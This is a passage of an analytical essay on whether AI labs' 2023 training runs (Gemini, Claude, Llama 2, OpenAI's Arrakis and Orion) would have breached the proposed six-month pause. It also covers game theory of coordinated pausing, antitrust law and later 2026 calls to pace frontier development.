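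Claude 2 mostly scored below GPT-4, with two exceptions. It scored 78.5% on MMLU against GPT-4's 86.4%, and Anthropic reported 88.0% on school mathematics problems, where GPT-4 had 92.0%. But Anthropic also reported 71.2% on the Python programming test that OpenAI had used, and GPT-4's published score was 67.0%. On the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, Claude 2 scored 76.5%, while Anthropic later listed 75.7% for GPT-4. A rule against systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 might therefore have covered Claude 2 if the phrase meant better at something, but not if it meant greater general ability, which is the more natural reading.

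Anthropic did not do a new large training run for its next release, Claude 2.1, which the *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* describes as "not a new base model". Its main new feature let users submit up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, which Anthropic had already trained Claude 2 to handle. A company can improve its product in this way during a pause.

It is unclear whether Anthropic was training Claude 3, which it announced in March 2024, during the window. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* gives no start date for training, but it states that the training data included public web pages as of August 2023, so the company cannot have finished pre-training before then. If Anthropic waited until it had all the data and began at once, the run could have overlapped with the window by no more than about seven weeks. The overlap could have been longer if it began with older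 text and added newer text later. Developers can change the data during a run, as Google did with Gemini. Anthropic may also have started after 22 September, when the minimum pause would have been over.

Compute estimates do not settle the question either. Epoch AI estimates from test scores that Claude 3 Opus, the largest version, used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which it describes as similar to GPT-4. An error of up to 2.2 times in either direction would put the figure anywhere from 0.7 to 3.5 × 10^25, so Opus could have used much less compute than GPT-4 or much more. Kaplan has since written that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's 2026 models were typically too high. If the same was true in 2023, Opus used less compute than GPT-4.

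However, Opus was the stronger model by test results. Under the standard method it scored 86.8% on MMLU, just above GPT-4's 86.4%, but it led by 84.9% to 67.0% on Python programming and by 50.4% to 35.7% on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 kept small leads on the law school admission test and the quantitative part of the graduate admission test. Most of these GPT-4 scores came from OpenAI's March 2023 report, and Anthropic noted that researchers had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4.

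The letter did not define whether its limit applied to compute or capability, and the difference would have mattered for Opus. A limit set at GPT-4's compute might have let Anthropic train Opus, because the company could get more capability from about the same number of operations. A limit set at GPT-4's capability would have forbidden it, but Anthropic could only have guessed before training that Opus would exceed the limit.

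### Meta

Meta published enough information for anyone to estimate its training compute. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained the family's largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens.

For a model of this kind, each token costs about six operations per parameter. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, belong to the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. The other four belong to the backward pass, in which the training software works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. The total is:

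6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is one twenty-fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. To match that estimate with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed 50 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. The run was also only about 50% larger than the one for the biggest original Llama model, which had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Meta's hardware figures provide a check on the calculated total. The run took 1,720,320 GPU hours (hours of work by a single chip) on Nvidia's A100. The A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second of the kind used in training, so the run could have used at most 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The calculated figure is 43% of this maximum, a plausible rate for chips that must keep exchanging data. Even the maximum is less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4, so no reasonable correction would bring Llama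 2 near the limit. All four sizes that Meta trained add up to only about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Touvron and colleagues reported that Meta's Llama 2 scored 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4, and 29.9% on Python programming, compared with 67.0%. They acknowledged "a large gap in performance" between Llama 2 and both GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

According to the model card, Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023. The pre-training data ends in September 2022, but some of the fine-tuning data is as recent as July 2023. The card does not give separate dates for the two stages. Since fine-tuning the chat version took several months, Meta had probably finished much of the pre-training by the spring. Either way, it kept working on the model for about four months of the proposed pause. This was consistent with the letter, which did not cover models weaker than GPT-4.

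If Zuckerberg had promised in April to observe the pause, Llama 2 could therefore still have come out on the same day. The promise would have held Meta back only if it had planned a much larger training run for that summer, and no such run appears in the published record.

Meta also delayed the release of a version with 34 billion parameters, which it had already trained, because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. Marcus had asked the Senate for this kind of restraint.

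### Microsoft

Nadella said OpenAI built the foundation models, the large general models on which Microsoft's products run. Microsoft's own language models that year were much smaller research projects. In June 2023 its researchers presented phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes Python code. They trained it for four days on eight A100 chips, or 768 GPU hours. The largest Llama 2 took more than 2,000 times as many GPU hours on the same kind of chip. A successor of the same size, phi-1.5, followed in September.

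These models were meant to show that carefully chosen training text could make up for size. They are another example of capability rising without more compute, but neither rivaled GPT-4. Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed seven developers, including Microsoft, and none of the 33 models on the list, which runs to mid-2025, is Microsoft's.

Microsoft could therefore have promised to pause its own training without giving up much, and almost nothing would have changed. It mattered to the pause chiefly as a supplier to OpenAI, which trained GPT-4 on supercomputers in Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since before the letter, so anything OpenAI trained above the limit in 2023 would have run on Microsoft's machines.

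Google supplied computing power to Anthropic, as Microsoft did to OpenAI, but on a smaller scale. Anthropic trained the Claude 3 models on hardware from Amazon and Google. Microsoft and Google could already track how many chips their customers used and for how long, so they could have helped to verify a pause.

Having suppliers monitor a pause would have been awkward. Outsiders would have had reason to doubt Microsoft's word because it had a stake in OpenAI, and Google competed with its own customer. A supplier may also be unable to tell one very large run from many small experiments without looking more closely than its contract allows. Still, the letter did not mention this option, and neither did any of the executives who said that nobody could monitor a pause.

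### Which runs crossed the line

The compute figures marked "estimated" are Epoch AI's. "Disclosed" means that the developer published the figure.

| Model | Training dates | Training compute | Tests against GPT-4 | Would the run have broken the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, PaLM 2 | Not disclosed; in products by 10 May 2023 | Not disclosed; probably below 10^25 | Behind | Probably not |
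| Google, Gemini Ultra | Gemini in training on 10 May 2023 (disclosed); start, end and size not disclosed | 5.0 × 10^25 (estimated) | Narrowly ahead on most | Very probably |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Not disclosed; released 11 July 2023 | Not disclosed; probably below 10^25 | Behind overall, ahead on coding | Probably not |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | Not disclosed; finished between August 2023 and March 2024 (inferred) | 1.6 × 10^25 (estimated) | Ahead on most | Unknown, because both the dates and the compute are uncertain |
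| Meta, Llama 2 (largest) | January to July 2023 (disclosed) | 8.4 × 10^23 (calculated from disclosed figures) | Far behind | No |
| Microsoft, phi-1 | Four days (disclosed), by June 2023 | 768 GPU hours (disclosed) | Not a general model | No |

The table can include only models that the companies disclosed, and Epoch AI's count has the same limit. Meta disclosed the 34-billion-parameter model it held back, but it did not have to, and a company that abandoned a large run or kept the result for its own use would have had little reason to mention it. The verdicts on Meta and Microsoft therefore apply only to known runs. Either company could have done a larger run without disclosing it, though that would have required thousands of chips for months, and many employees would have known.

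Compute figures also usually cover only the final training run. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its total development, including experiments, probably took more. In the summer of 2023, a company could have used a lot of compute on small experiments to prepare for a large run in October, while keeping each experiment below the letter's limit.

If the companies had announced a pause in March 2023, most of this evidence would also have come too late for the public to check that they were keeping it. When the six months ended on 22 September 2023, outsiders had Meta's full account of Llama 2 but only a few sentences about Gemini, from Google's May announcement, which gave neither its scale nor its training dates. Google published Ultra's test results in December, and Anthropic published the Claude 3 card in March 2024.

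## What reporting and later disclosures show about GPT-5

OpenAI published no training dates or compute figures for the models it built in 2023, so nobody can check Altman's denial as closely as Meta's account of Llama 2. The evidence consists of company notices, interviews, a court case and press reports that rely mostly on unnamed sources. Wong, Altman and Murati said that OpenAI was not then training a model it meant to release as GPT-5, which is very probably true. None of them said that OpenAI had no training run under way that the pause letter would have stopped, although a listener could easily have believed they had. That broader claim is unproven, and one of OpenAI's own products gives some reason to doubt it.

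### What OpenAI trained during the six months

OpenAI was probably training a large language model at the time of the first denials. According to The Information, its engineers began work in late 2022 on a model codenamed Arrakis that would run ChatGPT more cheaply than GPT-4. Success would also have shown Microsoft how fast OpenAI could produce new models while the two companies were finishing a $10 billion deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* adds that training began in the spring of 2023. The developers soon saw that the model performed too poorly and spent a month adjusting it, but OpenAI's leaders had ended the project by the middle of the year. The public heard of it only in October. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project*, noted that the news spoiled the impression that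 OpenAI was always winning.

Arrakis does not make the denials false. OpenAI wanted it to match GPT-4 at a lower running cost by using a sparse design, in which only part of the network works on each input. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Arrakis apparently fell short even of OpenAI's target. If the letter had instead set a limit on training compute, it might have covered Arrakis. A sparse model needs fewer operations for each word, but a developer can train it on more text with the same compute, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute Arrakis used.

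Before The Information's report, a pseudonymous leaker, FeltSteam, had described a more ambitious Arrakis. FeltSteam's account, which The Decoder also relays, said the model would generate images and video, make fewer factual errors than GPT-4 and act as an autonomous agent. Such a system would have been more powerful than GPT-4 by almost any definition. FeltSteam was right that a project called Arrakis existed, but that is little evidence for the other details, and The Information's sources described a more modest aim.

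GPT-4 Turbo is harder to reconcile with the wide claim. OpenAI announced it at its first developer conference on 6 November 2023, 45 days after the six-month window closed, and described it as cheaper and more capable than GPT-4. Its knowledge of events ran to April 2023. OpenAI had finished training the original GPT-4 by the summer of 2022, so it must have added the newer text through later training, at least some of which probably took place during the window.

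OpenAI did not explain whether it had trained GPT-4 Turbo from scratch or continued training an existing model. Read literally, the letter's ban on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 covered GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI described as more powerful. But the institute was mainly worried about the next large jump in scale and wanted developers to keep improving their existing models. Tangermann, writing in Futurism, called GPT-4 Turbo a "sped-up and slightly more cost-effective followup". The letter did not include a definition that would settle whether the ban applied to it.

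OpenAI's release of image analysis in the last week of September is not evidence of a new training run. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) treats the ability as part of GPT-4, and OpenAI had already shown it when it unveiled the model in March.

That month, The Information's *OpenAI Hustles to Beat Google to Launch ‘Multimodal’ LLM* reported on another project, a model codenamed Gobi that was to handle images as well as text from the start. The Decoder's *OpenAI could answer Google's Gemini with GPT-Vision and "Gobi"* reported that OpenAI had not yet begun training Gobi and that it might become GPT-5. This is the only report from the period that directly addresses the narrow claim, and it supports Altman.

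### When work on the successor began

On 18 July 2023, 63 days after Altman's Senate testimony, OpenAI applied to register "GPT-5" as a trademark. The application, filed with the US trademark office (USPTO, 2023), names OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the applicant. The filing shows that OpenAI wanted to reserve the name, but not that a model existed. US law lets a company apply for a name it sincerely intends to use later. TrademarkDir's *GPT-5 Trademark* gives 7 August 2025 as the date of first use, more than two years after the application. A company could also have good reason to claim such an obvious name before anyone else did.

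The filing is slightly at odds with the impression that GPT-5 was a distant idea, but it is consistent with Altman's statement to the senators that OpenAI had no plans to train the model in the next six months.

Those six months ended on 16 November. In a Financial Times interview published three days earlier, Altman disclosed that OpenAI was working on GPT-5 and hoped to raise more money from Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023). He gave no release date. BlockTempo, a Chinese-language news site, reported that he also said the new model would need more data, both from the public internet and from companies that owned private collections. Altman said that predicting the model's abilities was a guessing game until OpenAI trained it.

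The last remark matters most because it implies that the main training run had not started by the time of the interview. It also suggests that "working on GPT-5" then meant mostly collecting data and raising money, both of which the letter allowed.

In March 2024 Altman told Lex Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with where OpenAI needed to get to. Fortune (2024) quoted him as expecting the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to be as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. According to TechSpot, press reports that month claimed that GPT-5 was already in training. OpenAI itself did not confirm a training run until 28 May 2024 (date from Fortune, 2024), when a notice about a new board safety committee said it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" (OpenAI, 2024). The notice does not name the model. "Recently" could fit the March reports, but it could hardly refer to September 2023,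 eight months earlier.

The Wall Street Journal published an account of GPT-5's development on 20 December 2024, based on people close to the project. As summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, the Journal reported that the model, codenamed Orion, had been in the works for more than 18 months. OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and each time the software fell short of the researchers' hopes. TechSpot's summary adds that the first run went more slowly than expected, which suggested that a larger, full-scale run would take an extremely long time and cost far more.

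The project was more than 18 months old on 20 December 2024, so it existed by about 20 June 2023, in the middle of the six-month window. The first of the two runs may also date from then, and it was probably Arrakis. Both accounts describe an early attempt that proved disappointingly slow or inefficient, and no other large OpenAI run from those months is publicly known. If they were the same run, Arrakis was meant both to become a cheap model about as strong as GPT-4 and to test a design that OpenAI might use in GPT-5.

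This is the best evidence against Altman's denial, but it doesn't contradict him, because testing a design at smaller scale is preparing for GPT-5 rather than training it. Still, a senator who heard that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 would have wanted to know that it might be testing GPT-5's design on a large model at the time.

A second difficulty is that Microsoft had expected to see GPT-5 by the middle of 2024, according to the Journal's sources. If OpenAI had meant to test it for six months before release, as it had tested GPT-4, training would have had to finish around the end of 2023. A run that takes months would then have had to start by the autumn, perhaps before Altman's six months were up. But Microsoft may have formed that expectation after May 2023, and OpenAI may have planned a shorter period of testing. An investor's expectations are also weak evidence of OpenAI's training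 schedule.

### A dated timeline

In the table, "company" marks something OpenAI itself published or filed, "named" marks a statement by an identified person, and "unnamed" marks a press report whose sources the reporters did not identify.

| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Company |
| 29 March to early June 2023 | Wong, Altman and Murati deny that GPT-5 is in training | Named; Altman under oath on 16 May |
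| Spring 2023 | OpenAI begins training Arrakis | Unnamed |
| May 2023 | Musk and Altman arrange for Musk's lawyer to review papers on OpenAI's structure and its ties to Microsoft | Court record |
| By June 2023 | The Orion project exists (inferred from its reported length) | Unnamed |
| By mid-2023 | OpenAI drops Arrakis | Unnamed |
| 18 July 2023 | OpenAI applies for the "GPT-5" trademark | Company |
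| September 2023 | Gobi, a possible GPT-5, is not yet in training | Unnamed |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo | Company |
| 13 November 2023 | Altman says OpenAI is working on GPT-5 and implies that it has yet to train it | Named |
| March 2024 | GPT-5 is reportedly in training | Unnamed |
| 28 May 2024 | OpenAI has "recently begun" training its next frontier model | Company |
| 20 December 2024 | Orion has reportedly had at least two large runs | Unnamed |
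| 27 February 2025 | OpenAI releases Orion as GPT-4.5 | Company |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | Company |

### Why the name is a weak test

OpenAI released the model that people inside the company had expected to be GPT-5 as GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that OpenAI had called it Orion internally. Altman had said earlier that month that it would be the last model built by the company's original recipe of training ever larger models on ever more text. GPT-4.5 cost between 15 and 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, the model then in general use, and OpenAI was unsure whether it would keep offering GPT-4.5 to other developers.

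The name change followed disappointing results. OpenAI employees had told The Information that Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than the previous step, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck*. At about the same time, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had no plans to release anything people could regard as GPT-5, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI's unreleased new model may be showing slower rates of progress*. Weeks later the Journal was still calling the project GPT-5. The Decoder later described Orion as the intended direct successor to GPT-4o.

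The GPT-5 of August 2025 had a different origin. In *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati trace part of it to work that OpenAI made public in December 2024 on models that do better with more time and computing power to spend on a problem. Early excitement faded when researchers turned this work into a version that could chat with customers, and they looked to reinforcement learning for further gains.

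OpenAI could not have been training the eventual GPT-5 in the spring of 2023, because it had not yet developed some of the methods behind it. Altman's denial was therefore bound to be true of the model later released under that name. The name is almost useless for checking a pause, because a company can wait for a run's results before choosing it, whereas the run has a size and a budget from the start. If Orion had gone better, OpenAI would presumably have called it GPT-5, and a 2023 run that tested its design would look much more like the start of GPT-5 than it does now.

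### What insiders and the courts add

Unnamed sources are reasonably good evidence that a project existed. The Information cited two people familiar with Arrakis, who gave details such as the month OpenAI tried to fix it, and the Journal's later account of a troubled first run is consistent with theirs. That agreement is weaker evidence if both publications spoke to the same people, which outsiders cannot rule out.

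Such sources are much weaker on the points that would settle the dispute. "Spring" could mean late March or early June, so it is unclear whether Arrakis was running on 13 April, when Altman spoke at MIT, or on 16 May, when he testified. None of the reports gives a compute figure. An engineer may know one project well but not know what executives planned to call it, and a person who leaks may have a grievance or an interest in the company's share price. A report that a run had not started, such as the one about Gobi, is also reliable only if the source would have heard about the start.

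Details also change when other outlets repeat a report. The Information's opening paragraphs say that Arrakis ran less efficiently than OpenAI had expected, while The Decoder's summary says that it performed poorly and that development began in the autumn. Both may be right, but inefficiency and poor performance are different failures.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, both came out in 2025 and drew on insiders at length. Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees, according to The Nation (2025), whose review singles out the founding of Anthropic, the scramble to expand ChatGPT and the board's brief removal of Altman. Interviews conducted long after the events are good evidence of quarrels and motives, but few people remember which week a training run began. Logs from the computing cluster, or minutes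 of the meeting that approved the run, would be far better evidence of the date.

Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI, Brockman and Microsoft, which went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026, might have made such papers public. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the exhibits released in the first days, most of them emails and financial papers from 2015 to 2020. Those from 2023 concern OpenAI's structure and its relationship with Microsoft, not training. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026) notes that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, warned the lawyers against a broad trial over AI's dangers. The jury found for Altman because Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal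 jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. It therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and it made no finding on what the company was training in 2023.

TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* recounts that OpenAI's lawyer used the pause letter against Musk, asking why he had signed it without disclosing plans for xAI, his own AI company. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter".

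Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty, citing testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner. If that attack is right, Altman's word alone is weak support for his GPT-5 statement. But Murati had made the same denial in April 2023, when she led OpenAI's research, and her later testimony suggests that she was willing to depart from Altman's account. Musk's side also had a motive to produce any document showing that Altman had misled the Senate. The early exhibits included no such document, but this is only slight evidence in Altman's favour because the case was about something else.

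### The denial on its two readings

On the narrow reading, the statement holds up well. Altman made it under oath about a fact he was bound to know, and Murati and Wong said the same. The report on Gobi, Altman's remarks in November 2023 and the company's May 2024 notice all suggest that the main run began after the window closed. These sources are partly independent, since the 2024 notice had no bearing on whether people would believe a Senate answer from a year before. The evidence on the other side is the age of the Orion project and the likelihood that Arrakis tested a design for it. Both show that OpenAI was preparing for GPT-5 during the window, which Altman half acknowledged in June 2023 when he spoke of new ideas the company was examining. Only a document showing that OpenAI intended to release Arrakis, or some unknown run, as GPT-5 would overturn the narrow claim.

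The wide reading has much weaker support. Nobody at OpenAI asserted it, so the evidence comes from what outsiders have learned since. Arrakis probably fell outside the letter's terms, though that judgment relies on unnamed people's account of what OpenAI was aiming for. GPT-4 Turbo may have fallen within them, and the evidence for this is stronger because OpenAI itself described the model as more capable than GPT-4. OpenAI may also have done training runs that no one has reported.

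Even if the denial was true, it is poor evidence that OpenAI was holding back out of caution. In *What if GPT-5 didn’t meet expectations?*, written on the day the Arrakis story broke, Marcus said he had been thinking about Altman's Senate testimony for months, and doubted that a bigger model would fix the faults of existing ones. OpenAI may have delayed GPT-5 because it did not yet know how to build a model good enough to call GPT-5. Later problems with Orion make that explanation more plausible than it was in 2023.

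## Whether one company could have paused alone

The most common reason for refusing to pause was that a halt achieves nothing unless rivals halt too. Pichai gave this reason in March 2023 and said he saw no effective way to arrange a joint halt without governments. Hassabis later said that only the signatories would have stopped, and Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026 when it weakened its own promise to stop.

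This reason is about what rivals would do, and it leaves open what the speaker's own company would do if the rivals stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps separate these two questions.

### Two companies, two sets of payoffs

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause for six months without knowing what the other will do. Each scores the four possible outcomes on profit, reputation and safety combined. The scores below are invented, and both companies have the same ones.

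| This company | Its rival | Score in a prisoner's dilemma | Score in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Continues | Pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Continues | Continues | 1 | 1 |
| Pauses | Continues | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ only in the score for continuing while the rival pauses. That score is 4 if the company values a lead over its rival more than the safety of a joint pause, and 2 if it values the lead less.

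In the prisoner's dilemma, if its rival pauses, a company gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If its rival continues, it gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better either way, so both continue and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused. Promises do not help even if both companies sincerely want a joint pause, because each would gain by breaking its word once the other had stopped, and each knows this about the other.

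An enforcer, such as a government, could change that by taking 2 points from any company that continued. Continuing would then score 2 against a rival that paused and −1 against one that continued, and pausing would be better in both cases.

Rivals that can watch each other may be able to keep to a pause without a government enforcing it. Suppose the scores are weekly, the pause lasts 26 weeks, and each company restarts as soon as it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats from the first week gains 1 point for every week it stays hidden and loses 2 for every week after its rival finds out, so it comes out ahead only if it stays hidden for at least 18 weeks. A company that starts cheating near the end has to stay hidden for much less time, which is a drawback of any pause with a known last day.

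In the assurance game, a company that is sure its rival will pause does better by pausing too, scoring 3 instead of 2. It continues only out of fear that the rival will. If it puts the chance of the rival pausing at *p*, it expects 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from continuing, so it should pause whenever *p* is above one half. If being left behind would hurt the company badly, so that pausing alone scored −3 instead of 0, it would need to be more than 80% sure that the rival would pause. It is harder to be sure with more rivals. If a company has four rivals, each 90% likely to pause independently of the others, the chance that all four will pause is only 66%.

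In an assurance game, verification helps by making each company more confident that the others will halt, and by letting a company that sees a rival restart do the same before it has lost much. One company can also help by acting alone, because if it visibly halts first, its rival's best reply is to halt too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would take the lead instead.

### Which game Pichai described

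Pichai asked the Hard Fork hosts what an email telling his engineers to stop would mean if others were not doing the same. His question and Google's decision to keep training Gemini fit both games, because pausing alone scores 0 in each.

Pichai's remark about governments fits the prisoner's dilemma better, because companies in that game need someone to punish cheating, while in an assurance game they need only an inspector they all trust. But a government can also be an inspector, and he may have meant that nobody else could get every laboratory to negotiate. He also expected a common danger to create a shared will to act, which amounts to predicting that the 4 will fall towards 2 as racing comes to look more dangerous.

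The hosts did not ask whether Google would stop if OpenAI demonstrably had. An answer would be clear evidence of whether the companies were in an assurance game, and internal estimates of what Google stood to gain by training Gemini while OpenAI paused would be better still. The companies' conduct is weaker evidence. A company in an assurance game gains by opening itself to inspection, because this gives its rivals the confidence to stop. None of the five is known to have offered that in 2023, which counts somewhat against the assurance game, though the idea may not have occurred to them.

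Nadella's remarks about lost growth fit neither game. Verification will not persuade a company to stop if it would rather see everyone continue than everyone pause.

### What a willing company could have said

Pichai's argument was hardly an objection to the letter, which called for a pause by all key actors and for a government moratorium if they could not arrange one quickly. His argument explains why Google would not stop alone, but not why Google made no conditional offer, such as a public promise to stop when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did. In an assurance game, such an offer carries little risk because it binds the company only if the others accept. In a prisoner's dilemma, the offer is awkward because the company would do better to continue while the others paused, and their acceptance would oblige it to stop.

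Tegmark told The Guardian in September 2023 that competition had kept executives from halting. He also said that many of the corporate leaders he had spoken to privately wanted a pause. This account is second-hand, he named nobody, and executives had an obvious reason to sound sympathetic when talking to him. Even if it is accurate, it does not show which of the two games the companies were in, because in both they would rather all pause than all continue. It does imply that some leaders privately held a view they could have stated publicly, on the condition that rivals paused too.

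### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who study AI governance, proposed a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sets out its steps. Testers examine the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it, and the developers resume work once defined safety thresholds are met.

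This is a conditional pause that spreads from one company to the rest. Unlike the letter, it specifies what would start a pause and when work could resume, and it addresses Altman's complaint about pauses set by the calendar. But it probably would not have stopped any work in the spring of 2023, because no laboratory had reported a model that failed such a test.

The scheme ranges from a loose version, in which each laboratory decides for itself under public pressure, to a formal agreement signed by the laboratories. In a version between these, each laboratory contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. A shared auditor would determine whether a model had failed, so no company could hide a failure from the others. Checking that a rival had stopped training would require access to its computing records as well as its models.

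The legal risk of a joint pause comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause looks much like one of those. Felstead thinks a formal pausing agreement carries the greatest risk and that the auditor version is easier to defend. A company that pauses on its own runs little risk, because there is no agreement to challenge.

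Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. The features that make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

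So Pichai had a better case for involving governments than he made on the podcast. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. But the leaders did not cite antitrust among their reasons in the interviews and testimony of 2023, so it is more likely an obstacle they would have met later than the reason they didn't pause.

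### The same reason in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a conditional offer to slow or pause AI development, which nobody had made in 2023. In *When AI builds itself*, Clark and Favaro discussed recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design their own successors, and wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected that Anthropic would slow or pause if there were systems for checking on other developers and if those at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

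A company in an assurance game would talk this way, although "expect" falls short of a promise. The same passage also describes the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Clark and Favaro thought training runs were much easier to hide than missile silos. They pointed out that arms-control treaties had taken decades to develop inspection and trust, and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges. They wrote that a single laboratory could stop immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front.

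The post drew criticism. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group that doubts self-improving software would become an all-powerful autonomous system, treated it as an attempt to revive the old call for a pause. The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed on 28 July and had 1,386 signatories by a later count. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause.

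Amodei signed the statement, as did Clark and Kaplan from Anthropic, Pachocki and Mark Chen from OpenAI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Altman, Hassabis, Pichai, Nadella and Zuckerberg are not among the first twenty names on the list. However, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

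One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The laboratories were as free to do this in 2023 as in 2026.

The government did not give the signatories what they had asked for, and on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Executives who say that only governments can secure a pause may be right, but in 2026 the government that mattered most to them did not want to secure one.

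On 18 September, four paying chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging a joint slowdown and Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed. They cited the July statement as an earlier step and argued that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

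The plaintiffs do not object to a company choosing on its own to slow down. Four executives agreeing in public that slower development would be better also falls short of a deal with terms, and the complaint is only an allegation. But the complaint shows why a company's lawyers might dislike even a conditional offer, since rivals could quickly accept it in public. Amodei had anticipated this problem, and wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled talks between companies.

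In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also explained why he thought the 2023 proposal was wrong, for a reason unrelated to rivals. He wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then" because there was no good use for the extra time. He argued that the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong.

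This recollection came three years later and addresses only part of the letter, which called for time to develop shared protocols and new public institutions as well as to do research on models. Amodei wrote in 2026 that more time for public deliberation was surely good. But if the recollection is right, Anthropic would have declined to pause in 2023 even if every rival had offered to stop. Although rivals were no easier to bind to a pause in 2026 than in 2023, on Amodei's account there was more to gain by slowing down.

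A company may also keep going because it believes it is more careful than its rivals, whatever it thinks of a joint pause. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley supposed, for illustration, that things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in front and only 60% with anyone else there. Anthropic would then double the risk from 20% to 40% by stopping alone. But every laboratory can believe the same about itself, and they cannot all be the most careful.

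### Six weeks, and two to three days

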